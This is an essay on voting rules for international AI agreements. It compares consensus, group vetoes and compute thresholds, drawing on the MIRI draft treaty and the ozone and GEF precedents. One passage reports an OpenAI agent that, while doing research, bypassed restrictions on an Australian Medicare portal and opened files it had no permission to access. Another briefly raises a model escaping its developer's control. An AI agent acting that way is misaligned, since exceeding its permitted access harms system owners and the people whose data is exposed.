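A consensus rule makes all these goods depend on the least willing state. That does little harm if the good needs every country, since a state that will not cooperate can ruin it anyway. If the good needs only a few countries, the rule creates a new danger by letting any other state block it.

### Which AI measures need every state?

Applied to AI, Barrett's distinction gives a different answer for each measure.

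| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect if Maravia stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for testing models | One capable government, university or company | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Mainly the states where developers work | The others miss incidents that only Maravia knows about |
| Tracking new chips | The places that make chips and chipmaking equipment | Small, unless Maravian dealers resell chips in secret |
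| Locating chips already installed | Every state with large data centres | A gap as large as Maravia's stock of chips |
| Limits on training | Every state where somebody could carry out a banned training run | Depends on Maravia's chips and on how low the limit is |

Limits on AI training most resemble disease eradication, but the number of states whose refusal matters depends on where negotiators set the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that thinks AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. They deliberately set the limit low, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in 2025.

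The Maravian company from the chip-rule example owned 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed in sixteen-bit arithmetic, those chips would exceed the proposed limit in about fifteen days. If the limit were a hundred times higher, they would need four years. Although Maravia has no frontier developer, its refusal to join matters a good deal under the lower limit and very little under the higher one.

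As training methods improve, more states' refusals matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 2,000 chips to train today would take about 25 in four years. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do that research, so a country with hardly any chips could still undermine the agreement by giving some of them a place to work.

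Newly made chips are easier to track because so few places produce them. Taiwan, the most important of these places, is not a UN member, so a rule that gave every member a veto would not give it one. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without joining, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finding chips that companies have already installed is harder because inspectors need each host government's permission to enter the buildings.

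If one government refuses to share incident reports, the others usually lose only the information it would have provided, because the reports they do receive are still useful. But that loss can matter a lot if the danger starts in the country that stays silent. Barrett recalls that China concealed the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, and that the international rules then in force did not oblige it to report the outbreak, since they covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The equivalent for AI would be a dangerous model escaping its developer's control, and the government best placed to hear of it first would probably be an AI power's.

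### How a draft agreement treats states that refuse

Writers who want a worldwide limit on AI have tried to solve the problem of refusal in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) contained a draft treaty for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The more recent MIRI proposal sets out in detail what would happen to states that did not join.

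Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing economic sanctions where those offers fail.

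Under the draft agreement, only the United States and China would have a veto at the start. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement by consensus, and each member could overrule the technical body that runs it. The council could add members and invite other parties to join its debates. The stated reason for starting with two members is flexibility, since fewer governments would have to approve each change. The earlier arithmetic supports this, because two states that each block 1 per cent of measures would let 98 per cent through.

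A state that joined would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared sites. This would apply to any group of more than sixteen H100s, a low threshold given that sixteen cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If a Maravian university then wanted to do a training run of more than 10²² operations, roughly a week of computing on sixteen such chips, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve it in writing, and either could refuse. The same limits would apply in California and Shenzhen, where companies would lose far more than anyone in Maravia, but Maravia would have no say in changing them.

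If Maravia stayed out, the parties would deny it AI chips and the means to make them, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". They could impose sanctions and visa bans. If it seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, they could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work.

This is imposition, even though the draft would not legally bind Maravia. The parties could lawfully refuse to sell Maravia chips, but an armed attack on one of its data centres would break the UN Charter's ban on force unless the Security Council authorized it or the attackers could show self-defence. Maravia's consent would be void if it signed under threat of such an attack, but not if it signed to escape sanctions.

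The threat of penalties would also be more believable against a small state than a large one. Barrett argues that a threat deters only if the countries making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Exporters that refused to sell chips to Maravia would lose one small customer. Punishing the United States for leaving would hurt the remaining parties far more, so they might well not do it, just as other governments didn't punish it for rejecting Kyoto.

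Imposing rules on a country can still be justified. Scher and colleagues would answer that any country that built a superintelligence would endanger everybody, so Maravia cannot claim a right to take that risk on others' behalf. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the danger is. They report that many experts think future AI has around a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences thought that if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 10 per cent or more. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and a government could reasonably want stronger evidence before handing control of its data centres to two rivals.

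### Harm from AI that nobody agreed to

AI that no international rule restrains can also harm a state that never consented to its development. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions on its own, was researching public spending on medicine. It bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and accessed files it had no permission to open. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

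OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It also said its models had taken actions the company did not intend while looking for answers on several Australian government sites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also revealed delays in Canberra.

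The known harm was small, and Australia is a rich American ally with more means of complaint than most countries. Maravia might have learned of a similar breach later, or not at all. Vetoing every AI treaty would not have made Australia's portal any less exposed, because the agent reached it without one. A duty to report incidents might have shortened the wait, but the American government's cooperation mattered most, since OpenAI is an American company.

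In the same week that Albanese spoke publicly about the breach, he signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with leaders or foreign ministers of nineteen other countries and the president of the European Commission. The call asks companies for testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate standards, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross thresholds of capability. The signatories also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

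Kenya, South Africa and Singapore signed, while the United States and China did not. Singapore was one of the five countries that the United States singled out for chip licences two months later, so a government can want protection both from dangerous AI and from rules about it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards would need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

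Twenty governments are a small part of the UN's membership, and more than half of the twenty are European. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria did not sign at launch. The statement commits nobody to a treaty and does not mention voting. But it counts against the idea that only AI powers want common rules and that weaker states need to fend off those rules. A veto that blocked shared incident reports would deprive Kenya of something its president has asked for.

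### When would a veto be worth having?

A weaker state therefore faces two kinds of loss, one from bad rules that pass and one from good rules that fail. A simple test compares them. Suppose that a proposal comes before an AI body, and let:

- *w* be the chance that it is an imposition, which would do harm *D*;
- 1 − *w* be the chance that it is a good safety measure, which would bring benefit *B*;
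- *v* be the chance that a veto rule prevents the harm if the proposal is an imposition;
- *s* be the chance that the rule makes everyone lose the benefit if the measure is good.

On average, the veto rule saves *w* × *v* × *D* and costs (1 − *w*) × *s* × *B*. It is worth having, compared with a rule under which nobody can block anything, if

*w* × *v* × *D* > (1 − *w*) × *s* × *B*.

As an illustration, if each of 193 states has a 1 per cent chance of blocking, the failure rate *s* is 0.86. If an AI power gets round half of the refusals it meets, *v* is 0.5. With *D* equal to *B*, the condition becomes 0.5*w* > 0.86(1 − *w*), so the veto does more good than harm only if *w*, the share of proposals that are impositions, exceeds 0.86 ÷ 1.36, or about 63 per cent. None of these inputs is a measurement, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

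| Assumption | *v* | *s* | Size of stakes | *w* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.86 | *D* = *B* | 63% |
| Each state blocks 0.1 per cent of good measures | 0.5 | 0.18 | *D* = *B* | 26% |
| Half of the blocked good measures go ahead elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.43 | *D* = *B* | 46% |
| AI powers get round nine refusals in ten | 0.1 | 0.86 | *D* = *B* | 90% |
| Good measures prevent much greater harm | 0.5 | 0.86 | *B* = 10*D* | 95% |
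| Impositions do much greater harm | 0.5 | 0.86 | *D* = 10*B* | 15% |

A defender of the veto can fairly object that the starting case is biased, because it assumes that strong states escape half of the refusals they meet but supporters of a good measure escape none. Applying the same escape rate to both lowers the required share to 46 per cent. The objection is weaker for a measure such as data centre inspections, because supporters cannot go ahead without the host states. It is probably right for a rule that needs only the main AI powers.

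The result changes much more when a measure reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, a benefit larger than almost any harm an export rule could do. If *B* were a thousand times *D*, more than 99.9 per cent of proposals would have to be impositions before the veto did more good than harm.

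That result should make people suspicious of the method as well as the veto. An AI power could justify nearly any rule by claiming that it slightly lowers the risk of extinction, and few other governments could check the claim. *B* therefore has to reflect the chance that the measure works. If only one in a hundred such proposals would reduce the risk, *B* is a hundred times smaller.

An imposed rule can also do lasting damage. If a bad rule does Maravia 1 unit of harm a year, it does 3 units if states repeal it after three years and 30 if it lasts for thirty. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt to last perhaps for decades. They admit that it creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. A government that fears a permanent arrangement between Washington and Beijing has good reason to want a veto before the arrangement begins. But if repeal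 also needs unanimity, a state that profits from the bad rule can keep it in force. Extinction is irreversible too, so vetoing a needed rule can do permanent harm, just as imposing a bad one can.

Nobody knows the value of *w*, but AI powers' ability to act alone is a reason to think it is lower than their record suggests. If they keep their most one-sided measures, such as the American chip rules, out of bodies where other states could block them, the proposals they bring to those bodies will more often be ones for which they need other states' help. The Uruguay Round's patent rules are a reason not to rely on this argument too heavily.

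### The price of delay

A refusal that only delays a measure does less harm than one that ends it, but how much less depends on how fast the danger grows. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

At that rate, task length doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. If the trend held, systems that can now do tasks that take a person one working day would by then be able to do tasks that take 64 working days, or about three months. The length would have doubled once during India's four-month hold on the customs protocol in 2014, and three times, an eightfold increase, in the year between Copenhagen and Cancún.

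A system's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, and the trend may not last. If it continued for fourteen years, as long as the world waited for a permanent court after 1907, task length would double 42 times, from one day to more than ten billion years. Over a year or two, though, the trend gives a rough idea of how much AI systems could change while delegates argue about regulating them.

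A delay also weakens the text. If the computing needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a limit written today would in two years allow models that would take nine times the limit to train today. Negotiators could lower the limit before adopting it, but under consensus that would reopen the text to every objector. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the head of their technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, so the United States and China could each still stop it.

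Vetoes would cause only part of the delay. Governments would also need time to find the chips and train inspectors, and a majority can argue for years over a definition. It might be worth spending a few months to discover that a rule would shut down AI services in Maravia's hospitals, particularly if the danger were still some way off. A two-year hold on incident reports would be harder to justify, because governments could begin sharing them while they argued over everything else.

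## Which voting rules protect weaker states without giving each one a veto?

Governments already use voting rules between a bare majority and a veto for everyone. Weaker states can judge such a rule by whether it would stop a measure that most of them oppose, and by whether a single spoiler could use it to stop a measure that most of them want. Consensus fails the second test. The most promising alternative is a group veto, which lets a set share of a defined group of states block a measure together. The ozone treaty has had one since the 1990s.

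### The ozone treaty's two majorities

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties tighten limits on those substances as the science changes, without writing a new treaty. Under Article 2(9) (in the copy published by METI, Japan's economy ministry), parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the protocol already covers. They must receive a proposal six months ahead and make every effort to agree by consensus, and they can vote only "as a last resort". An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

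At first, an adjustment needed support from two thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A few industrialized countries used most of the chemicals, so together they could block an adjustment. Developing countries had no comparable protection. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to drop the consumption test. Under the amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

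Developing countries also won funding in London. China and India had not joined, and their growing production of refrigerators could have cancelled out other countries' cuts. The parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. Seven developing countries and seven others run the fund, and its voting rule also requires a majority of each group. If a developing country cannot comply because the promised help has not arrived, it can notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider its case. China and India got these terms without a veto, by staying outside a treaty whose success depended on their joining.

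The group majority now protects developing countries less than it seems to. Roughly 150 of the protocol's 198 parties count as developing. If all parties voted, 67 developing countries could block an adjustment by denying it a two-thirds majority, while it would take about 75 to deny it a majority of their group. The group majority matters more to the richer parties, which the developing countries could otherwise outvote. It protected developing countries more in 1990, when many of them had not yet joined. In general, a group majority adds protection to a two-thirds rule only for a group that makes up less than two thirds of the states voting.

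### Counting countries and money

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects mainly in developing countries, has a voting rule that counts both countries and their financial contributions. It began in 1991 under the World Bank, where a country's votes depend on its shareholding. Developing countries called for more democratic decision-making, and governments restructured the facility in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

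The Global Environment Facility's *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024) give sixteen of the Council's 32 seats to developing countries, fourteen to developed countries, and two to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Council decides by consensus, but if that fails, any member can demand a vote. A proposal then needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries, and the countries in favour must have given 60 per cent of all contributions. Recipients and donors can therefore each stop the other group from deciding alone. No single donor has given the 40 per cent needed to block a proposal by itself.

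Most Council members represent several countries, but they can cast each country's vote separately. If the fictional Maravia shared a seat with larger neighbours, its representative could still vote no on its behalf. Maravia's opposition would not stop the proposal but could delay it. The Council meets twice a year and normally votes only at the meeting after the one where members receive the written motion, so the proposal could wait six months, which is tolerable for a forestry grant but rather long for an AI safety measure.

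### Leaving out the state that broke the rules

In January 1992, as Yugoslavia broke up in war, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) made an exception to its consensus rule, known as consensus minus one. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) allowed members to act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, but only through political steps outside that state's territory. That July they used the exception to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. Yugoslavia returned in November 2000, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*.

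In a statement circulated at the United Nations, Yugoslavia complained that the CSCE was turning from a forum for dialogue into one for "accusations and punishment". The complaint was self-serving, but governments that fear being singled out by stronger ones have some reason to worry about an exception to consensus. Members have not used the exception since. *The Consensus Rule* (2020), a brief from the Helsinki Commission, a US government body, explains that a country facing isolation can usually find at least one ally.

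The exception also does not cover ordinary blocking, because an act such as refusing to approve a budget is not a gross violation. Hand, Helwig and Schlager's *Consensus Denied* describes Russia as regularly the only state opposed to a proposal, which then fails. In December 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had no place at the table of the OSCE, as the CSCE is now called, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine's foreign minister at OSCE* (2025). But the government of Belarus, a Russian ally, regards attempts to get round consensus as a misunderstanding of why the organization exists, according to Belarus.by's *Dapkiunas*. A second exception, which lets ministers send two members in a dispute to conciliation even if they object, has "never been put into practice", according to the OSCE.

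In 1994 the OSCE's parliamentary assembly suggested a broader change, "approximate consensus", under which decisions would need the support of 90 per cent of both the membership and the financial contributors. Blocking a decision on the membership count alone would take six of 57 members. The governments kept the old rule. The Helsinki Commission notes that if consensus is relaxed only for some decisions, a country that loses a vote can retaliate by blocking the budget. Zagorski argues in *A Contested Consensus Rule* that changing the rule would not by itself strengthen the OSCE.

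### Are the votes ever used?

Parties to the Montreal Protocol and members of the GEF rarely, if ever, vote. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments beginning in 1990, and the parties appear to have adopted all of them by consensus. The GEF Council also takes all its decisions by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*.

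An unused vote can still affect bargaining. A government that expects to lose a vote does better to ask for a small change than to hold out for a large one, and the majority may grant the change to avoid six months' delay. This effect is hard to prove, because a voting right that influences bargaining without being used looks the same from outside as one that nobody would dare to use. WTO members can also vote on most matters when consensus fails, but they did not call a vote when India held up the customs protocol in 2014. The parties to the ozone treaty have done better at tightening their rules, though they also had substitute chemicals and money to pay for them.

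A group veto also does not protect recipients from donors who can withhold money. In the early 2000s the United States pressed the GEF to distribute funds partly according to countries' past performance, and tied part of its contribution to reforms. Many recipient governments disliked the scheme. They had enough votes to defeat it, but the Council adopted it by consensus in 2005.

### A worked comparison

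A few refusals can block a measure under consensus but hardly affect a group majority rule. Suppose an AI body has 193 members, 140 of them developing countries, and a measure needs two thirds of all members plus a majority of both the developing countries and the rest. If each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, about two will refuse on average. The measure fails only if dozens refuse, so it almost always passes. Under consensus it would pass 14 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent if it could pass despite one objection.

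If 70 per cent of the developing countries object to a measure, 98 of them vote no. That leaves 42 in favour, short of the 71 needed for a majority of the group, so the measure fails. It would also fail under a simple majority, because even with the votes of all 53 other states it would have only 95 of the 97 it needs. In a body that every state has joined, developing countries are numerous enough to protect themselves under almost any rule that gives each state one vote.

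The difference is clearer in a smaller body. Suppose an AI agreement starts with 75 members, 30 of them developing countries, and 21 of those 30 oppose a measure that the other 54 members support.

| Rule | Would it stop the measure that 21 developing countries oppose? | Could one state stop a measure that the other 74 want? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No, 54 votes are more than the 38 needed | No |
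| Two thirds | No, 54 votes are more than the 50 needed | No |
| 60% of states and 60% of contributions | No, if the supporters have paid 60% | Only if it has paid more than 40% |
| Two thirds, plus a majority of each group | Yes, only 9 of the 16 developing countries needed are in favour | No |
| Consensus, except against a serious violator | Yes | Yes, unless it is the violator |
| Consensus | Yes | Yes |

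The GEF's voting percentages protect weaker states because the fund has many developing members. The same percentages would give weaker states much less protection in an agreement among chip-making and data-centre countries.

The break-even test from the discussion of catastrophic risk first assumed that consensus prevents the harm from half of all impositions (*v* = 0.5) and blocks 86 per cent of good measures (*s* = 0.86). For a group veto, *v* might be a little lower, say 0.4, because AI powers can split the group. Isolated refusals no longer block good measures, but a majority of the group may sometimes wrongly reject one, so *s* is set at 0.05. With equal stakes, the group veto does more good than harm if impositions make up more than 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11 per cent, of proposals, compared with 63 per cent under consensus.

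Compared with a group veto, consensus prevents a further 10 per cent of impositions but blocks a further 81 per cent of good measures. For a state that can choose between them, consensus is better only if impositions make up more than 0.81 ÷ 0.91, or about 89 per cent, of proposals. If a good measure is worth ten times the harm of an imposition, a group veto is worth having only when more than 56 per cent of proposals are impositions, so even this milder protection can do more harm than good when the danger is great. The most doubtful assumption is the one about *v*.

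### Buying half a group

In the 75-state example, an AI power that wanted its measure adopted would have to win over only seven of the 21 objectors, raising the number of developing countries in favour from 9 to 16. It could offer those seven governments quick chip licences and ignore the other 14. Under consensus, it would have to win over all 21. If negotiators required two thirds of the developing countries instead of a majority, the AI power would have to win over 11, but any 11 developing countries could also block a measure that the other 19 wanted.

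Public voting makes this sort of pressure easier. The GEF votes by roll call and records each country's vote, so a donor can see whether a government has done what it promised. A secret ballot would make bribes and threats less reliable, but it would also prevent citizens from knowing how their own government voted.

The group may also have no common position to defend. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 AI policy documents from four regional and economic forums and found that the African Union defends control over data as protection against "digital colonialism", while APEC, whose members include Indonesia and Peru, promotes the flow of data across borders. A rule on data could split developing countries in half, and the half that opposed it might fall just short of the votes needed to block it.

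### Who counts as a weaker state?

Any group veto needs a list of members, and governments will fight over who is on it. China calls itself a developing country and votes with the developing group under the Montreal Protocol. In an AI agreement, the same grouping would put one of the two main AI powers inside the group meant to check it. Singapore and the Gulf states also belong to the protocol's developing group, although they are among the richest countries in the world and the Emirates has negotiated its own terms for chips.

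The ozone treaty used a numerical threshold to limit argument over which countries qualified for its special terms. A developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. Negotiators on AI could use computing power in the same way, but their choice of measure would largely determine which countries counted as AI powers. A limit on each country's share of the world's advanced chips would put China among them. A limit per person would be more favorable to China because of its large population, but would count heavily against Singapore.

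The agreement would also have to specify how to assign chips to states. If it counted them by location, Malaysia might lose its place among the weaker states because of data centres that Western companies own. Counting by ownership would avoid that, though owners can use subsidiaries to conceal what they own. Whatever the measure, states near the cutoff would gain from misreporting, and somebody would need to update the list of weaker states as the technology spread.

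### Would AI powers accept being outvoted?

If the richer states hold a veto only as a group, a majority of them can still outvote the United States and China. Those two may then refuse to join, as the United States has with the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beneath international waters. Governments rewrote the Authority's rules in 1994 largely to satisfy Washington. Its Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but also needs the support of separate chambers, including small ones for the main mineral consumers and investors, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough note. The United States still did not join, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

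Proposals for AI bodies that specify voting rules tend to give the United States control in exchange for its participation. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes a joint project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For major decisions, such as whether to release a model, the main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so four founders together could block one.

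The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' test. The United States would then need about 15 more percentage points, which it could get from countries that bought in later, without any other founder's support. All countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to invest its own money to get one. The note concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but doubts that a broader one is feasible.

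MIRI's draft agreement would at first give vetoes only to the United States and China. Neither plan would let weaker states block a measure that most of them opposed. If the plans' assumptions about what AI powers will accept are correct, weaker states may do better to seek a group veto over a few decisions, such as lowering a threshold or cutting off a member's chip supply, than a group veto over everything a body does. Another known device is tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every member that does not opt out before a deadline.

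### Protections written into the treaty

A size threshold can protect weaker states without anyone having to win a vote, by exempting most of their companies from the start. Forethought's draft would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI proposal. The Maravian company in an earlier example would need about forty years to do that much training on its 2,000 chips. But this exemption is only as secure as the rule for changing it, because members of Forethought's project could lower the threshold, and more efficient training methods would give them reason to do so.

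Compensation works best if weaker states' duties depend on receiving it, because donors can otherwise forget their promises. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries accused of non-compliance could answer that the promised help had not come. Turobov and colleagues find that the regional forums they studied enforce their AI policies by helping members build skills and institutions rather than by imposing sanctions. Compensation could also include access to computing power. Chatham House suggests coalitions of countries that pool their computing resources, though these would still have to buy chips.

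An expiry date limits how long unfavourable terms can last. Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global satellite communications network, began in 1964 under interim agreements that guaranteed the United States more than half of the votes. The members replaced those agreements in 1973, once other countries had more experience and traffic of their own, and capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. Forethought's proposed AI project would have a similar review, with permanent terms due within five years of the project's success or by 2045, whichever comes first.

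Expiry dates are dangerous if one state can block renewal. In March 2024, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to renew a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the panel closed the next month. An AI safety measure should therefore expire only if a group of states or a majority declines to renew it.

### How a chip-tracking agreement might combine them

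A hypothetical agreement, which no government has proposed, would create a record of who holds advanced AI chips and where. Governments could then see when someone was gathering enough of them for dangerous training.

- **Duties.** Only chip sellers and data centres with the equivalent of more than 1,000 H100s have to report. Hospitals, universities and small companies are mostly exempt.
- **Access.** Buyers in member states that keep proper records have a presumption of approval for chip licences, and exporters' governments must answer within thirty days.
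- **Money.** A fund pays for registers and inspectors in weaker states. If the money does not arrive, a state's duty to run inspections is suspended, but its duty to report serious incidents is not.
- **Changes.** Members seek consensus for sixty days. They then vote, and need two thirds of all members and a majority of each group to lower the threshold or cut off a member's supply.
- **Violators.** A state accused of hiding chips has no vote on the finding against it.
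- **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless members renew it by the same double majority.

Suppose Maravia and the other 74 states from the earlier example join. When the AI powers propose to lower the threshold to fifty chips, 21 of the 30 developing members object and the proposal fails. Later, Maravia alone opposes a common form for incident reports, and the others adopt it anyway. Maravia could still complain if the form were expensive to complete, but the fund would cover the cost.

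The United States would give up some freedom to refuse licences in return for records and inspections that its officials cannot obtain by themselves in Johor or Jakarta. Malaysia, whose trade minister had to ask Washington who was importing chips, would have its own register. China would hardly report its chips under an agreement that helped the United States deny it better ones, so the agreement would probably begin without China and miss the largest concentration of chips outside the United States.

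The access clause would also be the easiest to break. If the United States denied a Maravian company's licence despite the presumption, Maravia could stop sharing its register, but the United States would lose only one small country's records. If all thirty developing members stopped together, the United States would lose records from many of the places where diverted chips are likely to go. The treaty could allow such a joint suspension in advance, so that members could respond to a breach without violating the treaty themselves.
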